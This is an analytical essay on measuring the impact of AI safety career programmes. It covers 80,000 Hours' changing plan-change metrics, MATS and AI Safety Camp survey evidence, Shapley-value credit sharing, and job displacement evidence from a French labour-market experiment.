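The published total was 154 points lower because 80,000 Hours counted only the net change in its all-time score. If it had already rated someone 10 and then raised the rating to 100, it added 90 points. It also subtracted points for seven career changes it had earlier rated 10 and then downgraded, and for four cases where it thought it had made someone's career slightly worse.

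Ten people accounted for more than half of the points before these adjustments, but that share depends on the weights. If 80,000 Hours had kept its earlier maximum of 10, the same ten people would have accounted for 10%. Its best guess at the time was that the weights should be even further apart, at 0.7, 10, 150 and 2,000, which would have raised their share to 68%. Staff had reasons for thinking that a few people had far more impact than the rest, but the total isn't independent evidence of this because they had built that belief into the weights.

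The annual trend was almost meaningless because the points were concentrated in so few people. The total fell by 23% in 2018 because the 2017 figure included the only change 80,000 Hours had rated 1,000. Without that person, the total would have risen by 31%. 80,000 Hours had estimated a 25% to 50% chance of finding another in 2018. Its forecast for 2019 was between 600 and 4,000 points on the updated weights, so almost any result would have been consistent with the organisation doing its job well.

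The timing of the points was also misleading, because 80,000 Hours assigned them to the year it learned of a change. People it advised between 2014 and 2016 had produced 1.0 points per hour of advising, compared with 0.7 for those advised in the second half of 2017 and 0.3 for those advised in 2018. 80,000 Hours thought the figures fell mainly because less time had passed since the later groups were advised. People took an average of 1.2 years after receiving advice to reach a rating of 100, and some took more than three.

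80,000 Hours had also estimated that it would record 1,100 points in 2018 if it shrank to one person who kept the website running and tracked plan changes. The actual total was about 600 higher, so roughly two-thirds of the year's points would probably have appeared with very little work that year. Because most of the points came from earlier work, dividing the total by the year's budget would be a poor measure of what that budget had achieved.

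The number of changes recorded also depended on how much effort staff put into finding them. Changes rated 1 fell by 145 in 2018, and 80,000 Hours thought this was mainly because it had done less to track them. It had removed several survey requests from its website, and the number of people who filled in a survey dropped from 6,680 to 3,909.

### A changing standard

80,000 Hours recorded 38 changes rated 10 in 2018, 24% fewer than the 50 it recorded the year before. It considered several explanations, including that its advice had become less effective. It also realised that staff had gradually become stricter about what deserved a 10. Staff re-scored several changes, but still expected the published number to be about 20% too low. If so, the true figure was around 47, and most of the decline came from the change in standard.

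This drift made the organisation look worse, so it was unlikely to be an attempt to inflate the results. It happened because the rules for assigning ratings weren't clear enough. If the standard had become looser instead, outsiders would have found the change just as hard to detect, and it would have produced apparent growth.

The 10s also came to include more people who were not yet having an impact. In 2016, 80,000 Hours judged that 72% of people with a 10 were already having one. In 2017 the figure was about 40%, because many more were entering graduate school to become researchers. A further 30% had changed their plans but not yet reached a major milestone, such as an offer from a graduate programme. The rating was supposed to allow for the chance that they would never become researchers, but a larger share of the 10s relied on forecasts in 2017 than in 2016.

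### Ajeya Cotra's follow-up

The most serious problem came to light in 2019, when Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Coefficient Giving, contacted some of the people behind the most valuable changes in the 2018 review. She asked them in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours, and some described a significantly smaller role for the organisation than it had claimed. According to 80,000 Hours, she estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

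80,000 Hours had already tried to allow for career changes that would have happened anyway. Its adjustments sometimes cut the value of a change by 80% or more and sometimes by 20% or less, but on average they were too small. They were furthest off for people who already had ties to effective altruism, since others in the movement often helped them change career too. Staff had also been too ready to believe people who credited 80,000 Hours with their career change.

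80,000 Hours had also overvalued speed-ups. Someone who enters AI safety two years early contributes two extra years, but may arrive with less skill and experience than if they had spent those years elsewhere. It had not properly subtracted this loss.

When 80,000 Hours reviewed its earlier claims, it found that five of the 21 changes it had ever rated 100 or more did not meet its new standard. Those five had been worth at least 500 points, more than all 487 changes rated 1 in 2018 combined. Errors in the lower categories can partly cancel out because there are so many changes, but there are too few at the top of the scale for this to happen, so a few mistaken case studies can alter the whole result.

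How much a factor of two matters depends on how one values the changes. 80,000 Hours believed that a typical change rated 100 was worth at least a year of additional work at the level of its own staff, and had taken 0.45 staff years to bring about. Halving that one-year benefit would leave it about equal to the staff time used. The donors and researchers had given values of $1 million to $3 million, compared with about $45,000 in spending, and halving those values would hardly affect the case for funding.

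Cotra's estimate applies only to the changes that 80,000 Hours had tracked. The organisation thought it had missed others, both good and bad, and was unsure how large the correction should be. Her follow-up is still stronger evidence than the original ratings, because the same people gave less favourable answers when asked more carefully.

80,000 Hours abandoned IASPC partly because it was inaccurate. The organisation had also put significant effort into the system, but many donors hadn't found it useful, and it often hadn't helped staff set priorities.

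### DIPY and CBPC

In 2019, 80,000 Hours spent about one full-time staff year building two replacements. One was a detailed evaluation of top plan changes, the few that it thought made up most of its expected impact. The other was a simpler count of criteria-based plan changes (CBPCs), which would cover many more people.

For the top career changes, 80,000 Hours adopted a unit called the discounted, impact-adjusted peak year (DIPY). According to the definition quoted by a commenter on *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review*, one DIPY is roughly the value, after discounting for time, of one year in the most productive decades of a promising person's career. The benchmarks for "promising" included a postdoctoral researcher working on a top problem at one of the world's 30 best universities, and someone in one of the 20 most important operations roles.

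In simplified form, the value of a career change is then

DIPYs = Σ *d*^*t* × (*a*ₜ − *b*ₜ)

where *a*ₜ is the expected value of the person's work in year *t* with the help they received, *b*ₜ is its expected value without that help, and *d* is a discount factor slightly below 1. Both values are in units of one peak year of the benchmark person.

Suppose someone leaves an unrelated career and does 20 years of work at the benchmark level. If there was a 30% chance that they wouldn't have moved without 80,000 Hours, the change is worth 6 DIPYs before discounting. If they would certainly have moved two years later, it is worth at most 2. DIPYs therefore distinguish a change that might never have happened from one that was only sped up, a difference that a rating of 100 could hide.

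It does not make the inputs any more reliable. If the 30% should have been 10%, the first change is worth only 2 DIPYs as well, and 80,000 Hours had been getting this kind of probability wrong. The impact adjustment is at least as uncertain. A career in a particular kind of AI safety research would be worth zero to someone who thinks the research is useless, and less than zero to someone who thinks it speeds up dangerous AI.

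CBPCs were meant to be quicker to rate, easier for donors to understand, and more consistent between raters. One of the criteria is at least a 30% chance that the person wouldn't have made the change without 80,000 Hours. In one user survey, 266 of 1,021 respondents (26%) met the criteria. The expected number of these changes that 80,000 Hours caused could be anywhere from about 80, if the chance was 30% in every case, to 266, if it was always 100%. The threshold alone doesn't narrow that range.

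A threshold can also rank the less effective of two programmes higher. Suppose one programme is credited with 100 career changes, each with a 25% chance that it wouldn't have happened otherwise, and another with 50 changes at 30% each. The first causes 25 changes in expectation and the second 15, but the first has no CBPCs and the second has 50. Adding up the probabilities would avoid this, but would bring back the individual judgements that the criteria were meant to replace.

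The survey respondents aren't a random sample of readers either. 80,000 Hours found that people who had changed their plans because of its work were much more likely to complete its impact survey if they subscribed to its newsletter. In April 2019 it removed the newsletter appeal from its homepage, which reduced sign-ups by about 40% for roughly eight months. It later said this might have harmed its evaluation.

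80,000 Hours recorded 188 CBPCs in 2020. It also added 12 top plan changes and removed one that no longer met its standard, for a net gain of 11. Neither number is comparable with the old points. The new system did support the conclusion that 80,000 Hours had probably produced fewer plan changes in both 2018 and 2019 than in 2017, despite a larger budget. The organisation suspected that rapid audience growth between 2015 and 2017 had given it a one-off boost.

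The new measures had some of the same problems as the old ones. CBPCs still appeared long after the work that had produced them, and staff weren't sure how well they tracked the top changes. The top changes still required many judgement calls. In 2020, 80,000 Hours also revised its estimates for past years again, lowering its estimate of plan changes per staff member by 20% for 2018 and 2019 and raising it for 2016 and 2017.

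### The review of 2023 to mid-2025

Two reviews later, 80,000 Hours had decided to focus on helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. 80,000 Hours (2025) describes in detail how much the organisation does.

| Measure | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 14.7 | 24.1 | 36.8 |
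| Spending | $3.15 million | $6.66 million | $10.38 million |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Average usefulness rating for calls, out of 7 | 5.91 | 5.88 | 6.03 |
| Clicks on job listings | 146,532 | 431,602 | 961,519 |

The review's main table for the whole organisation covers staff, costs and hours spent with its content. Those hours rose by 30% from 2022 to 2024. Neither the main table nor the advising table has a row for plan changes, DIPYs or CBPCs.

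The closest figures are unweighted counts of placements. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who in 2024 took up an opportunity they had found on its job board, and thought the true number might be up to three times higher. It also knew of 24 placements since 2023 in which its service for suggesting candidates to employers had made some difference. Someone who finds a job through the job board might have seen the vacancy elsewhere.

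The review also cites the 2024 survey of people in effective altruism, in which 34% of respondents named 80,000 Hours among the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact. This is evidence that many people value the organisation, but it relies on respondents' own judgement of its influence, as the plan-change surveys did before Cotra followed them up.

80,000 Hours wasn't raising money at the time and had considered not publishing a review. It said the review was more positive than it would have been if it were longer. It was still evaluating its work privately, and an internal analysis in 2025 led it to spend less on paid marketing. Its total spending more than tripled between 2020 and 2024, but the review's main tables don't include a count of career changes that outsiders could compare with that increase.

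## Would the participants have entered the field anyway?

People who apply to an AI safety programme have usually already decided they want to work on AI safety, and some would enter the field without the programme. It is hard to find out how many. In the 2026 audit of 17 programmes, every programme that mentioned a counterfactual had got its answer by asking its own participants.

### Who applies

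MATS looks for people who already have some background in AI safety. Before its winter 2023–24 round, it described the ideal candidate as someone who knew as much about AI safety as a graduate of BlueDot's alignment course, had done technical research at postgraduate level, and wanted a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. It encouraged others to apply too, but accepted 63 of 429 applicants. MATS also suggests that applicants get research experience through SPAR and technical skills through ARENA or ML4Good. Someone who follows that advice may have spent months on AI safety before the fellowship starts.

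According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026 (26%) had applied before. People who reapply after a rejection are probably also looking for other ways into the field.

Introductory courses have the same difficulty. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so its organisers will never know which of the participants' later steps resulted from it. "Never" is too strong, since organisers can compare participants with similar people who didn't get a place. But he was right that participants' later careers alone can't show what difference the course made.

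But people who want to enter a field don't always manage to. One alumnus told MATS that independent research was gruelling and lonely, and that they probably wouldn't be as committed to a career in AI safety without the community they had found at MATS. Prior interest makes it more likely that someone would have entered anyway, but nobody knows by how much.

### Asking the participants

Evaluators can ask participants what they would have done without the programme. Participants know their own plans and other offers better than any evaluator does, but their answers are still guesses and are likely to favour the programme.

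Someone who made friends on a fellowship and received a stipend may feel ungrateful giving a lukewarm answer. Hindsight adds to this bias, because once a person has a job in AI safety, the fellowship looks like the step that led to it and other routes become hard to imagine. Non-response adds to it too, as it does with placement rates. People also like to think they would have succeeded on their own, which creates some bias in the other direction, but this seems unlikely to fully offset the rest.

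Economists have checked answers of this kind against experiments. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, studied three American employment programmes that had randomly assigned people to take part or not. They used the experimental data to estimate how much each programme had helped different participants, and compared these estimates with the participants' own assessments. They found essentially no relationship in two of the programmes. In the third, Connecticut's Jobs First, they found a modest positive relationship, mainly among older participants, which they suspected was due to a better-worded question.

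*Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, a paper by Smith, Whalley and Wilcox on one of the three programmes, found that people's ratings were related to how much help they had received, how well they were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had changed since before the programme. These are natural things to go by, but someone who would have found work anyway also sees an improvement. An AI safety fellow who gets three months of mentoring and then a job has good reason to credit the mentoring, whether or not the job depended on it.

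AI safety fellows may be better at reasoning about counterfactuals than people on job-training schemes, but Cotra's follow-up with the people who made 80,000 Hours' top career changes gives some reason for caution about this.

### What MATS's alumni said

MATS has published more of these answers than most programmes. In its 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS didn't report the two answers separately, although they imply very different effects. Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance that the publication wouldn't exist without MATS, and "probably" means a 70% chance. MATS would have caused about 16% of the publications if everyone in the 78% chose "possibly", and about 55% if everyone chose "probably".

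It's also unclear whom the 78% covers. Only 68% of the 72 respondents had published any alignment research, so it is presumably 78% of those 49 or so people. That would be about 38 people, a little over half of the respondents and about a quarter of all the alumni MATS was trying to reach. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much early AI safety work appears.

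Needing MATS to produce a paper is also different from needing it to enter the field. A paper from a MATS project would almost by definition not exist without MATS, but its author might have written a different one elsewhere. The survey report has no equivalent figure for entering the field. The closest is that, among alumni who had got past the first round of interviews for a job, only 8% said MATS hadn't contributed to their progress. Saying that MATS contributed to an application is a much weaker claim than saying it was necessary for getting the job.

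In a 2025 survey, alumni most often said that MATS had helped them by improving their research or technical skills (32 people), strengthening their CVs (30) or giving them professional connections (24). These answers also do not show what would have happened without the programme, and MATS warns in its analysis that readers should treat them as subjective views.

In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These groups may overlap with the 78%, because people could choose more than one answer. One respondent who had organised two conferences reported that the conferences probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped them up by less than six months and by more than six months. The answers may have been about different conferences, but they can't be combined into a single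 estimate.

Some of the free-text answers are more informative. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without MATS. Another, who founded the research organisation Timaeus, found the question very hard but thought something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, more than a year later. If the claim about Apollo is right, MATS's role in its creation could matter more than all the other effects reported in the survey combined. But the claim is one person's recollection, and checking it would mean asking the others involved in starting Apollo what they had planned to do.

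MATS got around some of these problems in its winter 2023–24 round by asking at the start of the programme. It told the fellows to complete the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…". MATS reports that 24% would have been doing alignment research alone, 13% would have been doing it with a mentor, 21% would have been working at a technology company on something else, and 13% would have been taking classes. Up to 37% would therefore have been doing alignment research that winter anyway. (The true share may be lower, because MATS's summary says that people could give several answers.)

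The fellows gave these answers before the program had done much for them and before they knew how their careers would turn out, so the answers are better evidence than the alumni survey. But they cover only what the fellows would have done that winter. Somebody who would have worked at a technology company might have moved into AI safety by the summer, and somebody who would have done research alone might have given up. One fellow would have joined Astra, a similar fellowship in Berkeley, or continued with a PhD if Astra hadn't existed either.

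### Would they have come for free?

In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni also said they would have taken part in MATS with no stipend at all. The evaluation specialist behind the 2026 audit thought this was possibly the most significant finding in the report. She argued that people motivated enough to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field without MATS. MATS might therefore be reporting the effect of selecting motivated people as the effect of its program.

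The same answer could also mean nearly the opposite. People who would give up several thousand dollars a month to work at MATS for nothing must think it offers something they can't easily get elsewhere, such as good mentors and colleagues.

There are more ordinary explanations too. In an earlier survey, 35% of alumni said they would have come for free. When MATS asked some of those who had named low figures to explain, they mentioned savings, other funding, jobs they could go back to, and the housing, office and food that MATS provided. MATS pointed out that the alumni were answering after they had learned how valuable the programme would be for them, and that the survey couldn't reach anyone who had stayed away because the stipend was too low. MATS had asked the question to help set the stipend, which it then cut from $40 an hour to $30, saving enough to pay for about 18 more fellows.

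The 30% doesn't favour either reading, because the question removes only the stipend, and someone who would have come unpaid still needed MATS to exist. MATS could learn more by asking the same people both questions. If most of the fellows who would work for free would otherwise have been doing alignment research, the auditor's reading becomes much more plausible.

### An estimate for AI Safety Camp

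AI Safety Camp, whose participants work in small teams on a research project, has done more than most programmes to find out how many researchers it has added to the field. Its organisers commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy, which surveyed participants, tracked what they had done since, and published its findings in 2024. Arb estimated that 5% to 10% of participants had become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher.

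These percentages are far below a placement rate of 75% or 90%, but they are meant to exclude people who would have entered the field anyway. Arb's figures also imply that the camp spent only about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant, so it could be cost-effective even with a low success rate.

Arb worried about its estimate for the same reason critics worry about placement rates. The camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so participants who become much more active in research afterwards may not have needed it to enter the field. If half of the researchers Arb counted as new would have entered anyway, the cost per researcher doubles to between $24,000 and $60,000. Arb had no comparison group to rule this out. Its estimate is still more useful than a placement rate because it at least estimates the right quantity, and readers who think it too generous can adjust it.

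### The value of arriving sooner

Ryan Kidd, who oversaw MATS's alumni report, replied to the audit that MATS's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. MATS doesn't aim to be the only reason each of them gets hired, although he said it was for many alumni. He also argued that the strongest applicants would go somewhere better if they could. MATS pays less and has less prestige than a full-time job at a safety organisation, so people who choose it presumably don't have such an offer.

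This is a good reason to think that most fellows couldn't have started a comparable job on the day the fellowship began, but it doesn't show how long they would have had to wait for one. Someone might have received an offer three months later, about when the fellowship ended, and then the fellowship would hardly have sped them up.

The value of a speed-up also has to allow for the skills a person would have gained elsewhere, which 80,000 Hours had failed to subtract properly. In simplified form,

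net value = *s* × *v* − *g* × *L*

where *s* is the number of years gained, *v* is the value of a year of the person's early work, *g* is how much less their work is worth each year because they missed the other experience, and *L* is the number of years for which this makes a difference.

Suppose a fellowship brings someone into AI safety a year early, when a year of their work is worth half as much as an experienced researcher's. They would otherwise have spent that year as a machine learning engineer, and missing that experience makes their research worth 0.05 less in each of the next five years. The speed-up is then worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 of an experienced researcher's year. If the disadvantage lasted ten years, the speed-up would be worth nothing. If the person learns more in the fellowship than they would have elsewhere, *g* is negative and the speed-up is worth more than the year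 itself.

One MATS alumnus thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer if they had stayed in their previous job, where the technical problems were harder. Another said that without MATS they would have spent more time learning to code before turning to research later, so their total time programming would have been about the same.

The value of a speed-up also depends on when powerful AI is expected to arrive. Kidd wrote that artificial general intelligence is probably only a few years away. If a researcher's work matters only for the next three years, entering a year sooner adds a third of their useful career, compared with a thirtieth if it matters for the next 30. A short horizon also leaves less time for missing experience to do harm. With a three-year horizon, someone who was certain to enter the field in four years counts as a complete addition, because they would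 have arrived too late. Two funders who agree on every fact about MATS's fellows could therefore disagree by a factor of ten about the value of the speed-up, because they expect powerful AI at different times.

The published figures don't show how much MATS speeds up careers. Kidd quoted the 10% and 14% from the 2024 survey, but those answers are about publications. A better test would compare how long fellows and similar non-fellows take to get from application to their first safety job. Kidd said that MATS was working on a new analysis of its impact.

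### When several programmes help the same person

Even if every participant answered perfectly, it would be hard to credit a career change to one programme, because people often go through more than one. One MATS staff member spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners, a baseball team, and changed career in 2025 after taking courses from both BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. His staff biography mentions both programmes, and either or both may have been necessary for the change.

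Suppose one person needed both a course and a fellowship to become a researcher. The organisations that ran them would each be right to count one researcher as their counterfactual impact, as in 80,000 Hours' example of Sally. But adding the two counts together would be a mistake, because the field has gained only one researcher.

This can make a bad use of money look like a good one. An organiser of local effective altruism groups invented an example in which five organisations each spend $1,000 on the same person, who then has an extra $2,000 of impact. If all five were necessary, each can report two dollars of impact for every dollar it spent, but together they spent $5,000 to produce $2,000 of impact.

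If either the course or the fellowship alone would have been enough to bring someone into the field, neither gets any counterfactual credit, so the total credit is too low. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, compares this to Newton and Leibniz inventing calculus at roughly the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so neither had any counterfactual impact.

Sempere's solution is to divide the credit using the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. Imagine that the programmes join one at a time, and each gets credit for whatever it adds to the programmes already there. A programme's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of joining. For programme *i* in a set of *n* programmes, this is

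φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *v*(*S*) is what a group of programmes *S* would achieve without the others, and the sum runs over every group that doesn't include *i*.

If the course and the fellowship are both necessary, whichever is added second gets credit for the whole researcher. If either is enough, whichever is added first gets the credit. In both cases, each gets half the credit when averaged over the two possible orders, so the shares add up to one.

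In practice, a programme is more likely to improve someone's chances than to be strictly necessary. Take a person whose chance of entering the field depends on what they attend:

| Programmes attended | Chance of entering the field |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Course only | 40% |
| Fellowship only | 50% |
| Both | 80% |

If this person attends both, the counterfactual impact of the course is 0.3 of a researcher (80% minus 50%) and that of the fellowship is 0.4 (80% minus 40%). These add up to 0.7, although the two programmes together raised the chance by only 0.6. Shapley values avoid this by averaging what each programme adds when it is counted first and when it is counted second. The course adds 0.2 or 0.3, an average of 0.25, and the fellowship adds 0.3 or 0.4, an average of 0.35. These shares add up to 0.6, and neither programme gets credit for the 20% chance that the person would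 have entered anyway.

According to Sempere, the Shapley value is the only method that always divides the whole total, gives equal contributors equal shares, gives nothing to a contributor who never makes a difference, and lets one add up the shares from separate steps. It also doesn't depend on who acted first, which is useful for comparing training programmes because the last one someone attends before getting a job tends to look like the one that made the difference.

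### What a funder still can't tell

Calculating a Shapley value takes more counterfactual estimates than the ordinary method. For people who attended both programmes, the organisers can observe only the last of the four chances in the table and would have to estimate the other three. With five programmes, there are 32 combinations. If participants exaggerate how much they needed a programme, its Shapley value will also be too high.

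The shares also depend on who is on the list of contributors. The person who changed career was necessary too, and including them lowers the course's share from a half to a third. Adding a mentor and a donor lowers it to a fifth. In a made-up example from Sempere, a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that lead another 500,000 people to use a government's vaccination service. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets half the credit and its cost is $0.40 per vaccination. If the government counts as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets an eleventh of the credit and its cost rises to $2.20 per vaccination for the same work.

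A fair share of the credit for past results can also be a poor guide to what to fund next. Suppose a new researcher is worth $100,000 to a funder, and producing one requires both a course and a fellowship, which each cost $60,000 per researcher. If the course will run anyway, spending $60,000 on the fellowship produces $100,000 of value, so the fellowship is worth funding. But its Shapley value is only $50,000, so a funder who relied on that figure would reject it.

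If nobody has committed to either programme, the Shapley value gives the better answer. Running both would cost $120,000 and produce $100,000 of value. Two funders who each expected the other to pay, and each counted the full $100,000 as their own impact, would both go ahead and waste $20,000. If each counted only their Shapley share of $50,000, neither would fund their programme.

People who prefer counterfactuals have used the first of these cases to argue against Sempere's proposal. Its defenders reply that evaluators should treat a commitment as given once it is truly fixed, and divide the credit only among those still deciding. They add that other funders' plans are rarely fixed for long, because funders watch one another and adjust their giving the following year. A funder that supports both programmes does not need to divide the credit. It can compare their combined results with their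 combined cost, then estimate how many researchers the field would lose if it stopped funding one of them.

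## Would someone equally good have taken the job?

Even an exact count of the alumni who would never have entered AI safety without a fellowship could overstate how much the field had grown, because other people wanted many of the same jobs.

A placement enlarges the field only if the person wouldn't otherwise have entered it and the job wouldn't otherwise have gone to someone equally good. If an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken the job, the programme changed who does the work without adding to the amount done. This is called displacement, and it can happen even when an alumnus correctly credits the programme for their career.

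Alumni surveys can't detect displacement, because alumni rarely know who else applied. Employers do know, but none of the 17 programmes in the 2026 audit had published anything about what employers would have done without the programme's alumni.

### From 80 placements to 20

Take an invented fellowship with 80 alumni in safety jobs. Half of them would have entered the field anyway, which leaves 40. If half of the jobs would have gone to someone equally good, only 20 of those 40 people are net additions to the field. In general,

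net additions = *N* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*)

where *N* is the number of placements, *a* is the share of alumni who would have entered anyway, and *f* is the share of jobs that someone as good would have taken.

The multiplication assumes that *a* and *f* are unrelated. If the 40 people the fellowship brought into the field hold the 40 jobs that nobody else could have done as well, there are 40 net additions. If they hold the other 40 jobs, there are none. The true figure is probably below 20, because the strongest candidates tend to get the jobs that are hardest to fill and are also the most likely to have entered the field without help.

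The calculation treats the runner-up for each job as either equally good or no use at all. More often the runner-up is slightly worse, or the employer needs a few more months to find one. Suppose someone stays in a job for *T* months and each month of their work is worth *q*. Without them, the job would have stood empty for *m* months and then gone to someone whose work is worth *r* a month. The employer's gain is

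*T* × (*q* − *r*) + *m* × *r*

If the person stays for two years, the runner-up is 90% as good, and the job would otherwise have been empty for three months, the gain is 2.4 + 2.7 = 5.1 months of the person's work. In the simpler calculation, this placement would count as either one whole person or none.

A runner-up who takes another safety job may displace a third person, who may displace a fourth. If the chain ends with someone filling a job that would have stayed empty, the field grows by one, even though the programme's alumnus took a job with plenty of good applicants. Otherwise, someone doesn't get into the field and its size stays the same, though the alumnus may be better than the person who missed out. It also matters what the person who missed out does instead, especially if they go to work on making AI more powerful.

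The sum leaves out the value of helping people who would have entered the field anyway to start sooner or find jobs that suit them better. One commenter on the audit pointed out that many people default to technical research when their experience would let them do something more senior in operations or governance. A programme that steers a former manager away from a junior research post that many people want and into running an organisation's operations may fill a job that would otherwise have stayed empty.

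New organisations may be the largest omission. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations. If one of these founders hires ten people, the programme has helped create ten jobs. How much the field gains depends on where the money came from, since the same grant might have paid for ten jobs elsewhere. Another commenter, who has a background in education assessment, thought job creation was a basic difference between AI safety and higher education. Graduates mostly apply for kinds of jobs that existed before they enrolled, whereas many AI safety jobs appear while the fellows are still training, so it's hard to tell whether a programme created an opening or helped someone get it.

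### An experiment in France

No one has published a measurement of displacement in AI safety, but economists have measured it among young graduates in France. In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied a government programme that offered unemployed graduates intensive help finding a job.

An ordinary trial would offer this help to half of the job seekers in a town and compare them with the other half. Suppose 20 people in each half would have found jobs without the help, and its only effect is that two jobs go to people in the helped half instead of the other half. The trial would show 22 people in work against 18, an apparent gain of four jobs, although 40 of the job seekers find work either way.

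To get around this, the researchers randomised twice. They sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly chose one market each to offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its eligible job seekers. They then drew lots among the individuals in each market. This let them compare people who missed out in markets with the programme with people in markets without it.

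Nearly 30,000 people aged 18 to 30 took part. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, summarises the eight-month results in *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*.

| Comparison | Difference in the share with long-term jobs |
|---|---|
| People offered help, against others in the same areas | +2.5 percentage points |
| People not offered help, against people in areas without the programme | −2.1 percentage points |
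| People offered help, against people in areas without the programme | About +0.4 percentage points, not statistically significant |

Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from the losses of people who weren't offered help. Those losses reached 7.7 percentage points in the most competitive job markets. After twelve months, even the advantage over local peers had disappeared.

The table understates the gain for people who enrolled, because only 35% of those offered help accepted it. If the whole 2.5-point gain came from them, they gained about 7 points over their local peers, or 5 points over similar people in areas without the programme. The other 65% presumably lost about 2 points, like others in their area who got no help, and those losses nearly cancel the enrollees' gain.

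The French government paid private agencies to provide the help, largely according to how many people they placed in jobs. According to an early draft (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2011), an agency received €1,600 to €2,100 per person. It got a third when the person enrolled, a third when they found a job lasting at least six months, and a third if they were still employed six months later. An agency could earn the full amount even if another job seeker would otherwise have got the same job.

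The finding of displacement is less certain than the table suggests. The 2011 draft, marked as preliminary, reported no displacement. A year later, in slides with the same title, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) found losses among men but not women, and roughly estimated that participants had gained twice as many jobs through the programme as others had lost. The published paper concluded that the programme had very little net benefit. The slides also raise the question of which workers belong to the same job market. If young graduates also compete with older or less educated workers, some of the losses fall on people the study didn't follow.

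In another experiment, Crepon and Premand (*Creating New Positions?*) tested both conditions for a net addition at once, using subsidised apprenticeships in Côte d'Ivoire. They randomised which firms' openings the programme filled and which interested young people got a formal apprenticeship. This let them see whether the apprentices gave up other openings and whether the firms took fewer apprentices from elsewhere. Both effects were moderate.

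We can't apply the size of the French effect to AI safety. The French programme helped people search and apply for jobs, while a research fellowship may also make them better at the work, which benefits the employer even if somebody else misses out on the job. The number of jobs in a French town also changes little in eight months, and the 2011 draft points out that displacement is most likely in the short run, before employers have had time to create vacancies. Funding for AI safety has risen fast in 2026, so employers may be able to create jobs for good candidates.

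Displacement was worst where people with similar qualifications were competing for few jobs, and that pattern probably does apply to AI safety. The amount of displacement to expect there therefore depends on how many good candidates there are for each kind of job.

### Which jobs are hard to fill

A field-builder who reviewed about three years of writing on AI safety hiring in April 2026 found large differences between roles.

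| Role | Supply of candidates | Evidence of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Junior technical researchers | 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish research fellowships in 2026 | Weak |
| Senior researchers and research managers | Few | Employers lack people who can supervise juniors |
| Policy and governance staff | Perhaps several hundred people finishing fellowships each year | Some, for people with both technical and policy skills and for experienced political operators |
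| Operations staff and field-builders | Hundreds of applicants for many jobs, few of them suitable | Strong for senior roles such as head of operations |
| Grantmakers | 30 to 60 people worldwide | Funders say they miss good opportunities for lack of staff |
| Founders and leaders | Unknown | Anecdotes |

The reviewer had been in the field for four months and warned that she had relied heavily on a few organisations, particularly MATS and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving described how badly it needed grantmakers while it was trying to recruit them. She found almost no public information on what governance organisations need. Their jobs often require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or living in a particular city, which reduces the number of possible runners-up.

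The case for displacement is strongest in junior technical research. Even if the known AI safety organisations doubled their staff in a year, they would create only about one job for every two people finishing a research fellowship, and many of those jobs would be in policy or operations. Staff departures and other employers, such as universities, would provide more openings, but people who never did a fellowship would also apply.

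Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, says that it typically accepts about 3% of applicants and that similar programmes accept between 1% and 5%. With so many turned away, it is very likely that some of those rejected were as good as some of those accepted.

Having many applicants doesn't prove that the next one in line is as good as those accepted. Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, presumably because their staff think the remaining applicants aren't good enough. Someone who has worked with ML4Good said that a course with room for 25 might run with 15 people if only 15 applicants met its standard. The same person expected little difference between the 15th and 16th applicants, so a fixed standard may leave places empty even when some rejected applicants are nearly as good as those accepted.

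MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that many technical organisations have too few senior staff to supervise juniors, so they hire only people who need very little supervision.

This selectiveness can make displacement more or less likely. If an employer can supervise two more people and has ten good applicants, an eleventh good applicant who gets a job takes it from one of the ten. If none of the ten can work independently, the employer may leave the job empty, so a programme that trains someone to work independently adds a person to the field. In both cases many applicants are rejected and the programme's fellow is hired, so a placement rate can't distinguish them.

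Counting heads undervalues experienced people when a shortage of supervisors limits hiring. Someone who can supervise four junior researchers may make four more jobs possible, besides doing their own. An experienced head of operations can have a similar effect by running the hiring and management systems that a growing organisation needs.

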